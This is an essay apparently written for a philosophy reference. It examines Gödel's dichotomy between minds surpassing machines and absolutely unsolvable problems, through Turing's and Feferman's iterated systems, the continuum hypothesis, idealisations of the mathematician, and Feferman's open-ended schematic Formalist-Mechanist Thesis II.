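Gödel was not always an optimist. According to Koellner, Gödel's work in set theory led him to a statement that he at first thought might well be absolutely undecidable, and he hoped someone would prove that it was. He later rejected this view and hoped instead for a general theorem that no sentence is absolutely undecidable.

Wrigley (2019), in *Axiomatization and Incompleteness in Arithmetic and Set Theory*, reconstructs two of Gödel's arguments for optimism. One is that a sentence such as Con(S) encodes information about the system S, so it is exactly as evident as the axioms of S. Wrigley thinks this holds only in special cases. The argument is persuasive for PA, because one can see that all the axioms are true of the whole numbers. But someone might find each theorem of a system evident on its own without seeing that the system as a whole is correct. Gödel allowed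 for this possibility in his lecture.

The other argument is that human reason would be in some sense irrational if there were problems it could never solve. Wrigley replies that nobody could ever recognise an example of such a problem, so we would never have to accept both that a particular problem is unsolvable and that reason ought to be able to solve it. Reason would be limited, but not irrational in the way Gödel imagined. This defeats the argument as far as diophantine problems are concerned.

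Gödel also made the more concrete proposal of settling undecided arithmetical problems with new axioms. Feferman (1999) recounts in *Does Mathematics Need New Axioms?* that Gödel called for such axioms from 1931 until the end of his life and looked for them mainly among axioms of infinity. These state that sets of certain enormous sizes exist, and they can have consequences for whole numbers. One such axiom states that there is an "inaccessible" size, which the set-building operations of ZFC cannot reach from below. It implies that some set satisfies all the axioms of ZFC. No set can satisfy inconsistent axioms, so the new axiom proves Con(ZFC). The enlarged system cannot prove its own consistency, but a stronger axiom of infinity can prove it consistent.

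If a fixed rule generated all these axioms, they would form a single formal system, which could not prove its own consistency. So Gödel needed a way of finding them that no machine could follow. Sieg (2020), in *Gödel's Philosophical Challenge (to Turing)*, reports that in a 1972 note Gödel explored the possibility of a non-mechanical process that humans could carry out effectively to present ever-stronger axioms of infinity. Gödel did not specify the process.

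Gödel also accused Turing of a philosophical error, assuming that Turing had tried in 1936 to show that mental procedures cannot go beyond mechanical ones. Sieg argues that Turing did not try to show this. Turing accepted that mathematicians need non-mechanical steps of intuition to go beyond a particular formal theory.

### Extending arithmetic over and over

In 1939 Turing investigated how far such steps could lead. We start with PA, called T₀, and add Con(T₀) to get T₁, then Con(T₁) to get T₂, and so on. We then combine all these systems into one, add the statement that the combined system is consistent, and continue. Logicians number the stages beyond the finite ones with transfinite ordinals.

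Every stage must be a formal system, so combining infinitely many systems requires a program that lists them. Many different programs can list the same systems, and the next consistency statement refers to the combined system through the program. Turing proved that, with a suitable choice of programs, every true diophantine sentence becomes provable at some stage. Parsons and Sieg (2017), in *In Memoriam: Solomon Feferman*, note that short paths through the stages are enough.

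The proof uses a trick. Let φ be a true diophantine sentence. Write a program that lists T₀, T₁, T₂ and so on, and meanwhile searches for a counterexample to φ. Let T be the combination of all the systems that the program lists. If the program ever finds a counterexample, it is to list the system T + Con(T) as well. (A standard technique allows a program to refer to itself in this way.) Since φ is true, the program never finds one, and T is just the combination of T₀, T₁, T₂ and so on. Yet T + Con(T) proves φ:

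1. Suppose that φ is false. Then the program finds a counterexample and lists T + Con(T).
2. So T contains Con(T), and therefore proves its own consistency.
3. By the second incompleteness theorem, T is inconsistent.
4. This contradicts the axiom Con(T), so φ is true.

This is a valid proof, but nobody could use it to discover that φ is true. If φ were false, T would be inconsistent, so we must already know that φ is true to know that the extension is safe. An algorithm cannot choose the right programs for us either. If an algorithm could list all the safe programs of this kind and no others, it would also list all the true diophantine sentences and no false ones. Adding these sentences to PA would produce a sound formal system that proves every true diophantine sentence, which the first incompleteness theorem rules out.

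Consistency statements are not enough to prove every truth of arithmetic, because some truths have a more complex form. In 1962 Feferman replaced them with a stronger principle, uniform reflection, which states that if the system proves of each number that it has a given arithmetical property, then every number has it. Parsons and Sieg explain that a weaker version, which covers only one sentence at a time, does not even yield all truths of the form "for every x there is a y such that ...", where a computation can check the rest. With uniform reflection, Feferman could reach every arithmetical truth along suitable paths, but the difficulty of choosing a path remains.

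Georg Kreisel suggested that one may use a stage only after proving, at an earlier stage, that its place in the ordering is legitimate. Feferman took up this suggestion in 1961 when he studied how much mathematics one can justify without assuming a completed totality of sets. But if fixed rules determine which proofs justify a step, a machine can search for those proofs and list everything that the process yields. The result is again a single formal system that cannot prove its own consistency. Justifying the steps in any other way requires an insight that neither Turing's theorem nor Feferman's supplies. So the two theorems do not show that humans can solve every problem.

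Wrigley argues that Feferman's theorem supports the second alternative. He thinks the best model of the non-mechanical mind in Gödel's argument is a theory obtained by iterating a reflection principle over PA into the transfinite. A mind with an unlimited ability to do this could prove every arithmetical truth, but it would need what Wrigley calls the "Recursive Ordinal Selection Ability". He sees every reason to think that humans lack this ability and anything equivalent to it. He concludes that some arithmetical truths have no proof that humans can recognise.

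An optimist could reply that mathematicians may find truths in other ways, such as by using axioms of infinity. But a mind that could settle every diophantine problem, by any method, would have the oracle for Π1 truths that Koellner described in his criticism of Lucas. The optimist has to explain how a human being could have such an oracle, and Gödel's trust in reason does not explain it. Wrigley's argument makes the second alternative plausible but doesn't prove it, since it relies on a judgement about human abilities. It also leaves the first alternative open, because a mind could lack this oracle and still differ from every machine.

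### The continuum hypothesis

Discussions of absolute undecidability often concern a different kind of problem, Georg Cantor's continuum hypothesis. A set is uncountable if its members cannot be numbered first, second, third and so on. The hypothesis states that every uncountable set of real numbers has as many members as the set of all real numbers. If ZFC is consistent, it can neither refute the hypothesis, as Gödel proved, nor prove it, as Paul Cohen proved in 1963.

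The continuum hypothesis is not diophantine. A counterexample would be an infinite set of real numbers, which no computation could find by checking whole numbers, so proving the hypothesis undecidable would not prove it true. Even if it were absolutely undecidable, this would not establish Gödel's second alternative, which concerns diophantine problems. Adding either the hypothesis or its negation to ZFC yields no new theorems of arithmetic, because the methods of Gödel and Cohen change which sets exist but leave the whole numbers unchanged.

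Gödel thought the continuum hypothesis was definitely true or false, and from 1947 he called for new axioms to settle it. Feferman came to think it was not a definite problem. According to Parsons and Sieg, he held that the basic conceptions of mathematics are of structures, such as the number systems, rather than of objects in isolation, and that some of these conceptions are clearer than others. He considered the concept of a whole number clear enough to give every sentence of first-order arithmetic, the language of PA, a definite truth value. He already doubted this for second-order arithmetic, which also deals with sets of whole numbers. On this view, there is no fact about the continuum hypothesis for a proof to establish, so it is not an example of a truth that humans cannot prove.

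In 2000 Feferman supported his doubts by pointing out that the hypothesis was "independent of all remotely plausible axioms". Proving it absolutely undecidable in Koellner's sense would take more than this. One would have to rule out every axiom that anyone might ever justify, and so would need an account of what justifies an axiom. Koellner thinks this is why the question is so difficult, and he uses results from set theory to make it more precise.

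Clarke-Doane, in *What is Absolute Undecidability?*, asks whether any definition could support the inference from "undecidable" to "indefinite" for the continuum hypothesis without affecting ordinary axioms. He considers three:

- **No plausible axioms decide it.** This assumes what is in dispute. Keith Devlin finds plausible an axiom that implies the hypothesis, while Hugh Woodin has argued for principles that count against it.
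- **No axioms that most experts find plausible decide it.** This makes the matter depend on accidents. Matthew Foreman has proposed axioms that imply the hypothesis, and they might have won more support if he had had more graduate students.
- **Flawless reasoners could disagree about it.** These are people who make no logical mistakes, understand the concepts and consider everything relevant. Clarke-Doane thinks that this is the best definition, and that the continuum hypothesis probably satisfies it.

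But he argues that many ordinary axioms satisfy the third definition too. Hermann Weyl rejected a basic axiom of the calculus, and Edward Nelson rejected the principle of induction, which is part of PA. Neither seems to have been confused or careless. If the possibility of disagreement makes the continuum hypothesis indefinite, it also makes much of arithmetic indefinite. Then either flawless reasoners could be wrong about almost all of mathematics, or very few interesting mathematical sentences are definitely true or false.

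This is a serious problem for anyone who bases indefiniteness on disagreement. Feferman can avoid it because he relied mainly on the clarity of concepts, but he must then explain what makes one concept clearer than another. For diophantine problems there is a partial explanation. If such a sentence is false, a computation will eventually reach a counterexample, whatever mathematicians think of the axioms. The continuum hypothesis has no such test. Even for diophantine problems, someone as sceptical as Nelson could still ask what "eventually" means when a computation is too long for anyone to carry out.

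## What would it mean for mathematical thought to be mechanical?

Gödel gave the mind in his dichotomy unlimited time, so a computation too long for anyone to carry out is no obstacle to it. Gödel, Lucas and Penrose all rely on this and three other idealisations. Feferman takes two of the four from Stewart Shapiro's 1998 article "Incompleteness, Mechanism, and Optimism": the mind has no limits of life or memory, and it makes no errors. He adds that people can understand statements of any length in a fixed formal language, and that a "finite machine" is a Turing machine.

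### Unlimited time and memory

The dichotomy compares infinite sets of sentences, but no mathematician lives long enough to prove infinitely many theorems. All mathematicians together won't prove infinitely many either, since humanity will probably have died out by the time the sun stops supporting life. So "what humans can prove" has to mean what they could prove in principle.

Without this idealisation, the dichotomy is trivially true. Mathematicians will only ever prove finitely many theorems, and a simple machine could store and print them all, so the mind would not surpass every machine. Some diophantine problems would also be unsolvable, if only because they are too long for anyone to write down.

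Turing put no limit on his machines' time and memory either. He wanted to show that no computer can solve certain problems, and the result is stronger if it covers computers with unlimited resources. Idealising the mind but not the machine would be unfair, because the mind could then beat any real computer just by adding numbers too long for the computer to store. But as Feferman points out, idealising the machine makes Gödel's first alternative a very strong claim, because the mind would have to surpass every Turing machine, not just every computer that anyone could build.

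Koellner accepts these terms openly and restricts his question to the outputs of an idealised mind and an idealised machine. Defenders can also appeal to the distinction between competence and performance, which Shapiro borrows from linguistics. English speakers lose track of a sentence with a hundred clauses, but the limit comes from their memory, not from the rules of English. Similarly, a child who has learned to add ten-digit numbers has a method for adding numbers of any length.

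The comparison works for addition because we know the rules. Linguists also use a grammar to work out what speakers could say in principle. Nobody has such rules for mathematics as a whole, and to assume that a finite set of them exists is to assume mechanism. Without them, it is unclear what a mathematician would prove in a million years, during which she might also invent new concepts. Shapiro concluded that no plausible version of mechanism is precise enough for the incompleteness theorems to undermine it. This is a problem for mechanists too, since they need a precise thesis to defend.

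### Freedom from error

Mathematicians make mistakes, and some go unnoticed for a long time. Gödel's argument fails if human mathematics contains a contradiction, so it applies only to a mathematician who is at least consistent. A defender can treat errors as failures of performance and add, as Penrose does, that mathematicians trace and correct them.

This answer works well for slips such as a dropped minus sign, which the mathematician's own methods reveal. It works less well for a case like Frege's, where one of the basic principles led to a contradiction even when applied without error.

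Correction also complicates the comparison with machines. Consider a program that asserts every diophantine sentence, searches for counterexamples, and withdraws a sentence when it finds one. The sentences it never withdraws are exactly the true ones, and no formal system proves all of those and no false ones. So if we count the ideal mathematician's theorems as the assertions that survive all future corrections, this simple program "surpasses" every sound formal system in the same sense. But the program proves nothing, since its output never shows which assertions will survive. To exclude it, a defender has to imagine a mathematician who never asserts anything false, whereas real mathematicians make errors and correct them.

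### Sentences of any length

The theorems of a machine are sentences of a formal language. To compare them with human mathematics, we have to assume that such a language fully and faithfully expresses what mathematicians mean. The usual reply is that the dichotomy needs this assumption only for diophantine statements in arithmetic. Feferman answers that even then humans must be able to understand statements of unlimited size.

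This assumption matters because the unsolvable sentence in Gödel's argument contains a description of the machine that matches the mind. If that machine is as complicated as the part of the brain that does mathematics, the sentence may be too long for anyone to read. Real people would then fail to prove it for a reason unrelated to incompleteness. Lucas also needs the assumption, because he expects a rational being to follow Gödel's reasoning for any machine.

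A defender can say that finitely many rules build all these sentences from a few symbols, so anyone who understands the symbols and the rules understands every sentence in principle. That is reasonable as an account of meaning. Without reading a program, one can understand the claim "this program never prints a contradiction", though one could hardly judge whether it is true.

### How the mind works and what it can prove

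Even if we grant all four idealisations, Feferman objects that the debate rests on an equivocation between how the mathematical mind works and the totality of what it can prove, as he had already pointed out in 2006 and 2009. He compares this with the study of language, where linguists want to know how speakers generate correct sentences, not what the total collection of them is. Two grammars can generate exactly the same sentences in different ways, and at most one of those ways may be how speakers do it.

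Feferman traces the problem to Gödel's identification of formal systems with Turing machines, which he calls the source of a "crucial misdirection" (2009; reprinted in *Feferman on Foundations*, Jäger and Sieg 2017). The equivalence between the two guarantees only that they produce the same theorems, and does not cover how anyone arrives at those theorems.

In his earlier review of Penrose, Feferman called it "ridiculous" to suppose that mathematicians look for a proof as a machine can, by going through all the possible proofs in turn. They find proofs through heuristic reasoning, insight and inspiration, building on what they already know. George Pólya and others have described some of the patterns in this reasoning, but there are no general rules. One can check a proof mechanically only after someone has found it, and even then usually only in principle. In the notes to his 2009 paper,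 Feferman cites a "massive amount of anecdotal evidence" that mathematical research is creative and not mechanical.

He also wrote in the review that understanding is the aspect of mathematical thought "that machines cannot share with us". In November 2026 Levent Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis with the AI model Claude, so machines now have a good deal of whatever ability it takes to find a deep proof. His point about exhaustive search doesn't depend on his remark about understanding, since neither a person nor a computer could find a long proof that way.

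The equivocation weakens the arguments of Lucas and Penrose less than one might expect. If the mind works by following an algorithm, with no input from outside, then some machine can list everything it proves. Showing that no machine can do this would therefore also refute the claim that the mind works mechanically. This inference is valid, and their arguments fail for the reasons given earlier.

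The converse inference fails. A machine that lists exactly what humans can prove might do it by exhaustive search, and we would learn nothing from its existence about how people find proofs. Feferman thinks a mechanist should be trying to explain how they do. In 2009 he called for an "informative, systematic account" of how the mathematical mind works, one that "squares with experience". In a short commentary on the paper, Wilfried Sieg proposes that logicians start by extending proof theory to the informal proofs that mathematicians actually write.

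The condition about outside input also matters. A. E. Lyngzeidetson and Martin Solomon suggested in 1994 that a machine which constantly interacts with its surroundings could receive input that no algorithm could produce. The machine would respond by fixed rules, but a Turing machine might not be able to generate the list of theorems it proves. Feferman replies that nothing built into such a machine could ensure that it proves only truths.

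### Two formalist-mechanist theses

Feferman gives the name Formalist-Mechanist Thesis I to the version of mechanism that Gödel, Lucas and Penrose discuss. Under this thesis, all mathematical theorems, actual or potential, form "the set of provable sentences of some formal system". The thesis concerns only mathematics, so someone could accept it and still deny that the rest of human thought is mechanical.

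Feferman suggests that anyone who wants to state mechanism in logical terms at all should say that the axioms and rules of a formal system constrain the mind. They determine which steps are allowed but not which step to take, much as the rules of chess leave the choice of move to the player. The mind would then resemble the program of a nondeterministic Turing machine, whose instructions can permit several next steps. As Lucas noted in 1961, a deterministic machine can list the same theorems by trying every choice in turn, so the two machines differ only in how they reach the theorems.

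Feferman found it hard to believe that any familiar system, from PA to ZFC and beyond, underlies mathematical thought as people experience it. His main reason was that a formal system has a fixed language, a feature logicians take for granted. Formalist-Mechanist Thesis II drops the fixed language and states that an "open-ended schematic formal system" completely constrains mathematical thought. Such a system has finitely many axiom patterns and rules, which apply to any concept that mathematicians later add to the language.

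In logic, anyone who accepts that "P and Q" implies P accepts it for all statements, including statements with words that nobody has coined yet. Feferman extends this idea to mathematical principles such as induction and Zermelo's axiom of separation, which states that for any set and any property, the members of the set that have the property form a set.

Induction is the principle that if 0 has a property, and n + 1 has it whenever n does, then every number has it. PA cannot state this for all properties at once, so it has a separate induction axiom for each formula written with its symbols for equality, zero, successor, addition and multiplication. Feferman comments that this infinite bundle of axioms makes "metamathematical but not mathematical sense". His open-ended version is a single principle with a variable P, and anyone who accepts it is committed to it for any meaningful property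 they come across.

To see what difference this makes, add to the language of PA the word "true", applied to sentences of PA, together with Tarski's axioms for it. Tarski proved that no formula of PA defines this property, so PA's own induction axioms don't cover it. The open-ended principle does, and a mathematician can now argue as follows:

1. Every axiom of PA is true. For PA's induction axioms, this follows by applying the open-ended principle to the property "φ is true of n", for each formula φ.
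2. The rules of inference lead only from truths to truths.
3. By induction on the number of lines in a proof, every theorem of PA is true.
4. "0 = 1" is not true, so PA does not prove it. Hence PA is consistent.

This is a proof of Con(PA), which PA cannot prove. If we add "true" but allow induction only for the old formulas, we cannot carry out steps 1 and 3. The enlarged system cannot prove its own consistency, but we can add a new notion of truth for the enlarged language and repeat the argument.

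### Is the language of mathematics open?

Many people hold that the language of set theory can define every mathematical concept. Feferman agrees that this is nearly right for present-day pure mathematics, but he lists exceptions. Category theory studies whole classes of structures and the maps between them, and set theory can directly treat only "small" categories, those small enough to be sets. The constructive mathematics of L. E. J. Brouwer and Errett Bishop rests on notions that set theory, which uses classical logic, does not directly account for. For knots and random variables, set theory arguably offers only substitutes that share the main expected properties of the originals. Feferman also doubted that all the concepts of set theory have a definite meaning, as his view of the continuum hypothesis shows.

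Two further reasons do not depend on particular branches of mathematics. By Tarski's theorem, no language of this kind can define truth for its own sentences. Adding a notion of truth produces a larger language with the same limitation, and so on without end. The other reason is historical. Mathematicians have been adding concepts since ancient Greece, and Feferman thought it would be "hubris" to suppose that they will ever finish.

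Some of these reasons matter more than others to Gödel's dichotomy. The dichotomy concerns diophantine problems, so a new concept is relevant only if it leads to new theorems about whole numbers. A set theorist can grant that knots are not sets and still maintain that the sets that stand in for them yield the same arithmetic. Tarski's theorem is much harder to answer, because the notion of truth leads to a proof of Con(PA). The historical argument makes it likely that the vocabulary will keep growing, but not that the growth will follow no rule.

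### Does Thesis II straddle the dichotomy?

Feferman offers his proposal as an "admittedly rather speculative" way of straddling the dichotomy. On this proposal, mathematical thought is mechanical in that its finite stock of principles never changes. But the theorems need not all come from one formal system, since nobody can predict which concepts will enter the language. Gödel's argument for unsolvable problems starts from a single system S that matches the mind, and under Thesis II there may be no such system.

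Whether the two theses differ depends on how new concepts arise. Feferman notes that they are equivalent if one basic language can express every mathematical concept. The same is true if the language keeps growing but a fixed algorithm produces each new concept and its axioms, because a machine could then run the algorithm and list every theorem. Gödel's second alternative then follows if humans are consistent. If no algorithm produces the concepts, the theorems may go beyond every machine, and the first alternative may be true. Thesis II therefore allows someone to accept Gödel's first alternative and still hold that fixed rules govern all mathematical reasoning, but it does not provide a way out of the dichotomy.

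It is less clear how much those rules exclude. The proof of Con(PA) needed Tarski's axioms for truth as well as open-ended induction. Feferman allows new concepts to come with "specifically associated principles". If any axioms may enter this way, a finite stock of schemata hardly constrains mathematics.

Feferman's technical work contains a partial answer. In *Reflecting on incompleteness* (1991), he wrote that Gödel's theorems show that no single formal system is adequate for analysing mathematical thought, except in fairly restricted parts of mathematics. (By 2011 he was more cautious, and held that the theorems cannot disprove Thesis I.) To replace the transfinite sequences of systems he had studied in the 1960s with something simpler, he defined the "reflective closure" of a schematic theory, a finite procedure for generating what someone implicitly accepts by accepting the theory.

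He later developed this into the "unfolding" of a schematic system, which is meant to include just the operations, concepts and principles that one is committed to by accepting the system. *Solomon Feferman Publications* lists two papers with Thomas Strahm on the unfolding of arithmetic, from 2000 and 2010. Unfolding keeps arbitrary axioms from being added along with new concepts. But a machine could list the theorems that the finite procedure of 1991 generates, so closing one theory under reflection in this way cannot by itself take the mind beyond every machine. That would require concepts that the starting theory does not already determine.

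Open-ended principles can also lead to false conclusions when applied to vague concepts. Feferman's example is a "feasibly computable number", a number that someone could actually compute. The number 1 is feasible, and if n is feasible then n + 1 seems to be feasible too. By induction, every number is feasible, which is false. PA avoids this problem because no formula of its language expresses the concept. Feferman admits that his systems are not immune to faulty concepts, so they share the weakness he found in Lyngzeidetson and Solomon's machines. He applies the schemata only to "meaningful" instances, but no schema determines which concepts are meaningful. Mathematicians have to judge that, and Thesis II does not explain how.

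Feferman concedes that Thesis II is no easier to disprove than Thesis I, since the same empirical defence applies to both. In practice it may be even harder to refute, because its defenders can attribute any unexpected theorem to a new concept. But mathematicians could still provide evidence against it if they kept accepting axioms of infinity that concerned only sets and membership, and no finite list of schemata yielded them all. They would then be exceeding the supposed constraints without changing their vocabulary. Gödel expected new axioms of roughly this kind.

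In favour of the thesis, Feferman cites the ordinary experience that modes of reasoning constrain mathematics, and logicians' success in formalising so much of it. He judges the evidence from mathematical practice for Thesis I to be "practically nil".

### Neural networks and the mind as a whole

Lucas asked Feferman how well Thesis II fits a mechanistic view of the whole mind. In reply, Feferman distinguished two mechanistic theories in cognitive science. In the digital model, which he associates with Turing and John von Neumann, the mind is a computer running a program. In the connectionist model of James McClelland and David Rumelhart, it is a network of simple units that learns by adjusting the strengths of their connections. He holds that those who argue from Gödel's theorems target only the digital model.

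Feferman's exemption for connectionism is understandable as a remark about process, since a trained network contains no list of axioms and its units do not apply rules of inference. But it overlooks his own distinction between how a mind works and what it can prove. The Gödelian arguments concern what a system can prove, and a network that runs on an ordinary computer is also a program. A Turing machine can compute everything the network outputs, including after training on a given set of data. If Lucas's argument worked, it would therefore refute this kind of connectionism too. A network could escape only if it had something that no Turing machine can simulate, such as infinitely precise connection strengths or a source of uncomputable input.

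Feferman wrote that he believed "something like" Thesis II, but did "not subscribe to any mechanistic conception of the mind as a whole". In his review of Penrose, he had doubted that any single theory would ever explain human cognition. He expected that scientists would still need psychology, physiology, biochemistry, physics and computational models of all kinds, and he criticised Penrose for replacing one "nothing but" theory with another.

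Feferman also thought that Thesis II leaves room for a partial freedom of the will. Mathematicians reason under fixed principles but can choose which steps to take and which concepts to introduce, just as people can choose how to move within the laws of nature. These choices may not be free, because something in the brain might determine which of the permitted steps a mathematician takes. Feferman acknowledged that he had no convincing argument for genuine free will, and claimed only that the laws of thought, as far as we know them, may leave such choices open.
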